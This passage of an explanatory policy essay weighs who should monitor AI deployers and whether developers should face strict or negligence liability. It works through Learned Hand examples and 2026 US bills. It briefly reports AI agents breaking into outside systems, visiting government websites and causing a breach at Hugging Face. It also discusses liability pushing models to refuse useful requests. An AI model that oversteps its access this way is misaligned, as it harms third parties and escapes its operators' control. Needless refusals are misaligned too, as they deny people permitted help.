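In the hypothetical case, the journalist's letter connects particular attacks with a particular army and integrator, which no classifier could do. If the integrator's software calls the developer's servers, investigators can search the integrator's account for the days before each attack. They might find the victims' names and the scores the model gave them. They would still not know whether the victims were fighters, but they could tell whether the integrator had broken a ban on targeting.

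Under a zero-retention contract, the developer could see only that requests had risen sharply before the attacks, which would be weak evidence. If the army ran its own copy, the developer could ask the integrator whether anyone had kept a log, but the integrator might lie or refuse to answer. The developer could withhold the next version because of a refusal, even though the refusal would prove nothing about the attacks.

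## Economic arguments about who should bear the duty

Monitoring costs money and misses much misuse, so lawmakers thinking of requiring it must decide whether it is worthwhile and who should do it. Courts use the Learned Hand formula to compare a precaution's cost with the expected harm it prevents, and lawmakers can use it too, before anyone is hurt. On who should take the precaution, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should put the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it for the least money.

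### A worked example

Suppose that misuse by a deployer would cost its victims $50 million, and that monitoring would cut the yearly probability from 2% to 1%. Monitoring is then worth

(0.02 − 0.01) × $50 million = $500,000 a year

Suppose monitoring by the developer would halve a 2% risk of a $50 million loss, preventing $500,000 of expected harm. If monitoring costs the developer $300,000, the developer should do it. But if the deployer can reduce the risk by the same amount for $100,000, perhaps by having its own staff check the logs, the deployer should do it instead. Requiring both would probably be wasteful. If the developer's monitoring also halved the 1% risk left after the deployer's, it would prevent another $250,000 of expected harm at a cost of $300,000.

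If the deployer is honest and solvent, it may not matter much which party the law makes liable. A developer liable for the whole loss could offer the deployer a $150,000 discount to do the checking, and both would be better off.

This no longer holds if the deployer cannot pay for the harm. A deployer with only $4 million can't lose more than that, so cutting the risk by one percentage point saves it $40,000 in expected damages, and it won't spend $100,000 to do so. A deployer that victims cannot sue at all, such as a foreign army with legal immunity, saves nothing by cutting the risk. Both cases provide a good argument for putting the duty on the developer, even though its monitoring costs three times as much.

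The argument is less clear if the deployer is itself the wrongdoer. It could prevent the harm at no cost by not committing the wrong, but it does not want to, so somebody else has to watch it. Monitoring will probably achieve less in this case, because the deployer can hide what it is doing or switch to another model. If the developer's monitoring cuts the risk only from 2% to 1.8%, it prevents $100,000 of expected harm, a third of what the monitoring costs. Anyone who wants developers to supervise dishonest deployers therefore needs evidence that developers can stop them.

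### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that developers should pay for certain harms no matter how careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law already makes people pay for injuries from such activities because the activities are dangerous even when done carefully.

Under a negligence rule, a careful developer usually pays nothing for the harm that its precautions fail to prevent. In the example, monitoring leaves a 1% chance of misuse, or $500,000 of expected harm a year. If the developer earns a $300,000 profit on the contract, it will keep supplying the deployer, even though the expected harm exceeds the profit. Strict liability would give it a reason to raise the price, find a better safeguard or turn the customer away. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece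 of AI Governance* that this use of liability directly addresses the core policy problem.

Under strict liability, victims would also no longer have to prove what the developer did wrong. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026) proposed a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends strict liability for developers and some deployers when someone uses AI to attack critical infrastructure or cause harm with weapons such as biological ones. Its argument is based on the insolvency problem, since a small, hostile group could never compensate its victims.

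Some disasters are too large for even a developer to pay for. In AXRP's 2024 podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil gives the examples of human extinction and an accident that kills a million people. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* outlines his solution, which combines compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure. If a release had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $1 billion. A court hearing a case about a much smaller accident from the same release could add punitive damages that reflected this risk.

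In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) also argues for a stricter rule. He cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, like Anthropic in the case of the false murder tip, was slow to notice what its own model had done.

### Proposals in Washington

By autumn 2026, several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, and Congress was debating who should pay. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), the Republican senator Josh Hawley announced a bill on 29 September that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy agents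 to commit crimes. By 1 October, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced legislation on hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

Hawley's standard is far more lenient than strict liability. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than negligence. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing on 30 September, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

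The CLAIM Act, which the Democratic representative Lori Trahan proposed on 7 October, may matter more for misuse by deployers. Most victims of a deployer are third parties. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Senators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026), so the secretary could act before anyone was hurt.

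The Trump administration has mostly preferred voluntary commitments. But in October, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had visited government websites, the White House ordered leading developers to disclose known "rogue AI" incidents immediately and help the affected organisations repair any damage. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) calls this the closest the administration had come to a mandate.

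Much of this debate concerns agents that do things nobody asked for. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to hold companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. A developer is plainly the best party to fix an agent that breaks into computers on its own, but it is much less clear that a developer is the best party to stop an insurer from cheating its customers.

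### What strict liability could discourage

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the better basis for most claims. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general strict liability rule, the developer would have to pay for the theft. He also imagines a university that carelessly fine-tunes a model for diagnosing rare diseases. The university may be liable for a wrong diagnosis, but he sees no reason to blame the developer unless it had grounds to think the university careless.

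His underlying objection is that developers would pay for all the harm their models do but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose the contract in the example earns the developer $300,000 and gives other people benefits worth $400,000 that it can't charge for. The total benefit of $700,000 exceeds the expected harm of $500,000, but strict liability would make the developer refuse the contract. Weil replies that governments should subsidise activities with such benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that even a heavily subsidised developer would have a reason to make its model refuse useful requests that a few people might misuse. That seems right for everyday uses, because no government could design a subsidy for each kind of answer.

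Weil's case is stronger for a narrow set of extreme capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan objects that the boundary would be hard to draw, because a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or attack them. He also notes that courts have generally refused to apply the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to companies that only sell dangerous products. This supports Ryan Calo's doubt that courts would adopt strict liability for AI, although Congress could change the law. According to Axios, Calo expects judges to resist strict liability at least as long as they think the technology benefits society.

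Weil also argues that negligence law fails when nobody knows of a precaution that would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use.

Strict liability can also fail to deter harms larger than a developer can pay for. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth less than $1 trillion chooses between two ways of releasing a model. Each carries a 1% chance of disaster, but the disaster would cost $5 trillion under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer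 took reasonable care.

In the earlier example, a deployer with $8 million would face the same incentives. Under strict liability, doing nothing costs the deployer an expected $160,000 a year, while monitoring costs $100,000 plus $80,000 in expected damages, so it does nothing. If monitoring protected it from a negligence claim, it would pay only the $100,000. Weil's best reply is compulsory insurance, because an insurer could charge more for the riskier choice, but insurance works only for insurable harms.

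### Investigation, open weights and competition

Ramakrishnan worries most that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, as negligence law already does. He thinks strict liability would at best partly solve this problem. It would make the developer's carelessness irrelevant to whether it is liable, but proof that the developer knew of a danger could still lead to punitive damages, and proof that its model caused the harm would hurt its case even more than under negligence law.

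When an attacker uses a hosted model, victims may be able to prove it from the developer's logs. If the attacker runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, the developer has no logs, and victims may never establish which model the attacker used. Strict liability could therefore reward a developer for releasing open weights, the riskier form of release. Under negligence, a court could at least treat that choice as careless.

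Kahn reports the opposite concern, that strict liability could limit open-source development. A developer might stop publishing weights if it expected victims to trace attacks to its model, but might publish more if it expected them to fail. Supporters of a narrow rule can reply that it would not affect most open models, and that a developer should hesitate before publishing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

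Kahn also warns that developers might move into their customers' markets. If a developer has to pay for harm done by a customer that sells hospital software, it may prefer to sell the software itself, keeping the profits and controlling the risks. The developer could instead require the customer to buy insurance or to reimburse it for damages. But the Future of Life Institute complains that developers already use contracts to push liability onto small firms that can't test or fix the models. A law banning such contracts would protect those firms from lawsuits but give developers another reason to compete with them.

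Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could allow extra damages against developers that failed to investigate or disclose harm, and make directors personally liable after a catastrophe if they had not hired independent investigators. He doubts this would be enough. In 2024 he thought detailed regulation might be premature, but he now thinks the law must require developers to investigate risks and must empower independent parties to check their work before anyone is hurt.

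Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes almost the opposite of Weil's approach. Private bodies overseen by the government would certify developers that volunteered, and certified developers would be protected from tort liability for their customers' misuse. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) compares this kind of arrangement with liability and with no-fault compensation, and suggests that immunity could in principle encourage companies to be open. Immunity would also remove a reason to supervise customers. In the example, an immune developer would save $300,000 by not monitoring, so the certifier would have to require monitoring wherever it was worthwhile.

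### Dividing duties between developers and integrators

Lawmakers can regulate the upstream developer that trains a model, the downstream firms that adapt it, or both. Williams and colleagues expect that lawmakers will need to require upstream developers to reduce the risks of later modifications. They are more cautious about regulating downstream firms, which are numerous and varied, but think it may be justified where those firms can raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

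The developer can do some tasks more cheaply because it serves many integrators. If 1,000 integrators each spent $100,000 on a similar misuse scanner, the total would be $100 million, while the developer might build one for all of them for $5 million. But an integrator usually knows much more about its own clients. It can find out whether a clinic's doctors check the model's advice, which the developer could not learn from a scanner on its own servers.

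The cheapest-avoider principle therefore assigns different steps to different parties. The developer could run common scans and check its direct customers' identities, while the integrator could check its own clients and how they use the product. Anat Lior, another law professor quoted by Axios, similarly thinks that leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to harm. The law would need to specify each party's tasks, because otherwise each might assume that the other was monitoring use.

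### When the victims are in another country's war

Trusilo and Danks base their moral argument about dual-use AI in conflict on what a developer could foresee, not on who can prevent harm most cheaply, so a developer keeps some responsibility even if the army could prevent the harm for less. They suggest that developers test civilian models for possible uses in conflict, watermark the weights, and monitor and report such uses.

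War also exposes a weakness in the Hand formula. Courts often base damages for a death partly on lost earnings, so the same attack can appear less costly in a poor country. If a court valued the loss at $5 million instead of $50 million, monitoring would be worth only $50,000 a year and the developer could skip it. Few people would accept that a developer may take less care because the likely victims are poor. Lawmakers could avoid this by giving every life the same value, but that is a moral choice, because the formula doesn't specify how to value a life.

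### Costs that nobody has measured well

The example assumes that monitoring costs $300,000 and halves the risk, but neither assumption has good public figures behind it for ordinary business customers. Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% extra computing covers classifiers for a few weapons-related subjects. It leaves out investigators' wages, wrongful suspensions and the business a developer loses when customers object to monitoring.

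Small changes can reverse the result. If 1,000 honest customers would each pay $250 a year to keep their requests private, monitoring costs $550,000 in total, more than the $500,000 of harm it prevents. Even without that privacy loss, monitoring costs $300,000 and has to cut the yearly risk by at least 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. Without better measurements, economists cannot show that developers should monitor all their customers, or that developers could do it more cheaply than deployers. It is also unclear whether strict liability would mainly improve monitoring or simply reduce the number of customers.

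The case for acting on a specific warning, such as the journalist's letter, depends much less on these figures. A $50,000 inquiry would pay for itself if it cut the chance of another $50 million loss by 0.1 percentage points.
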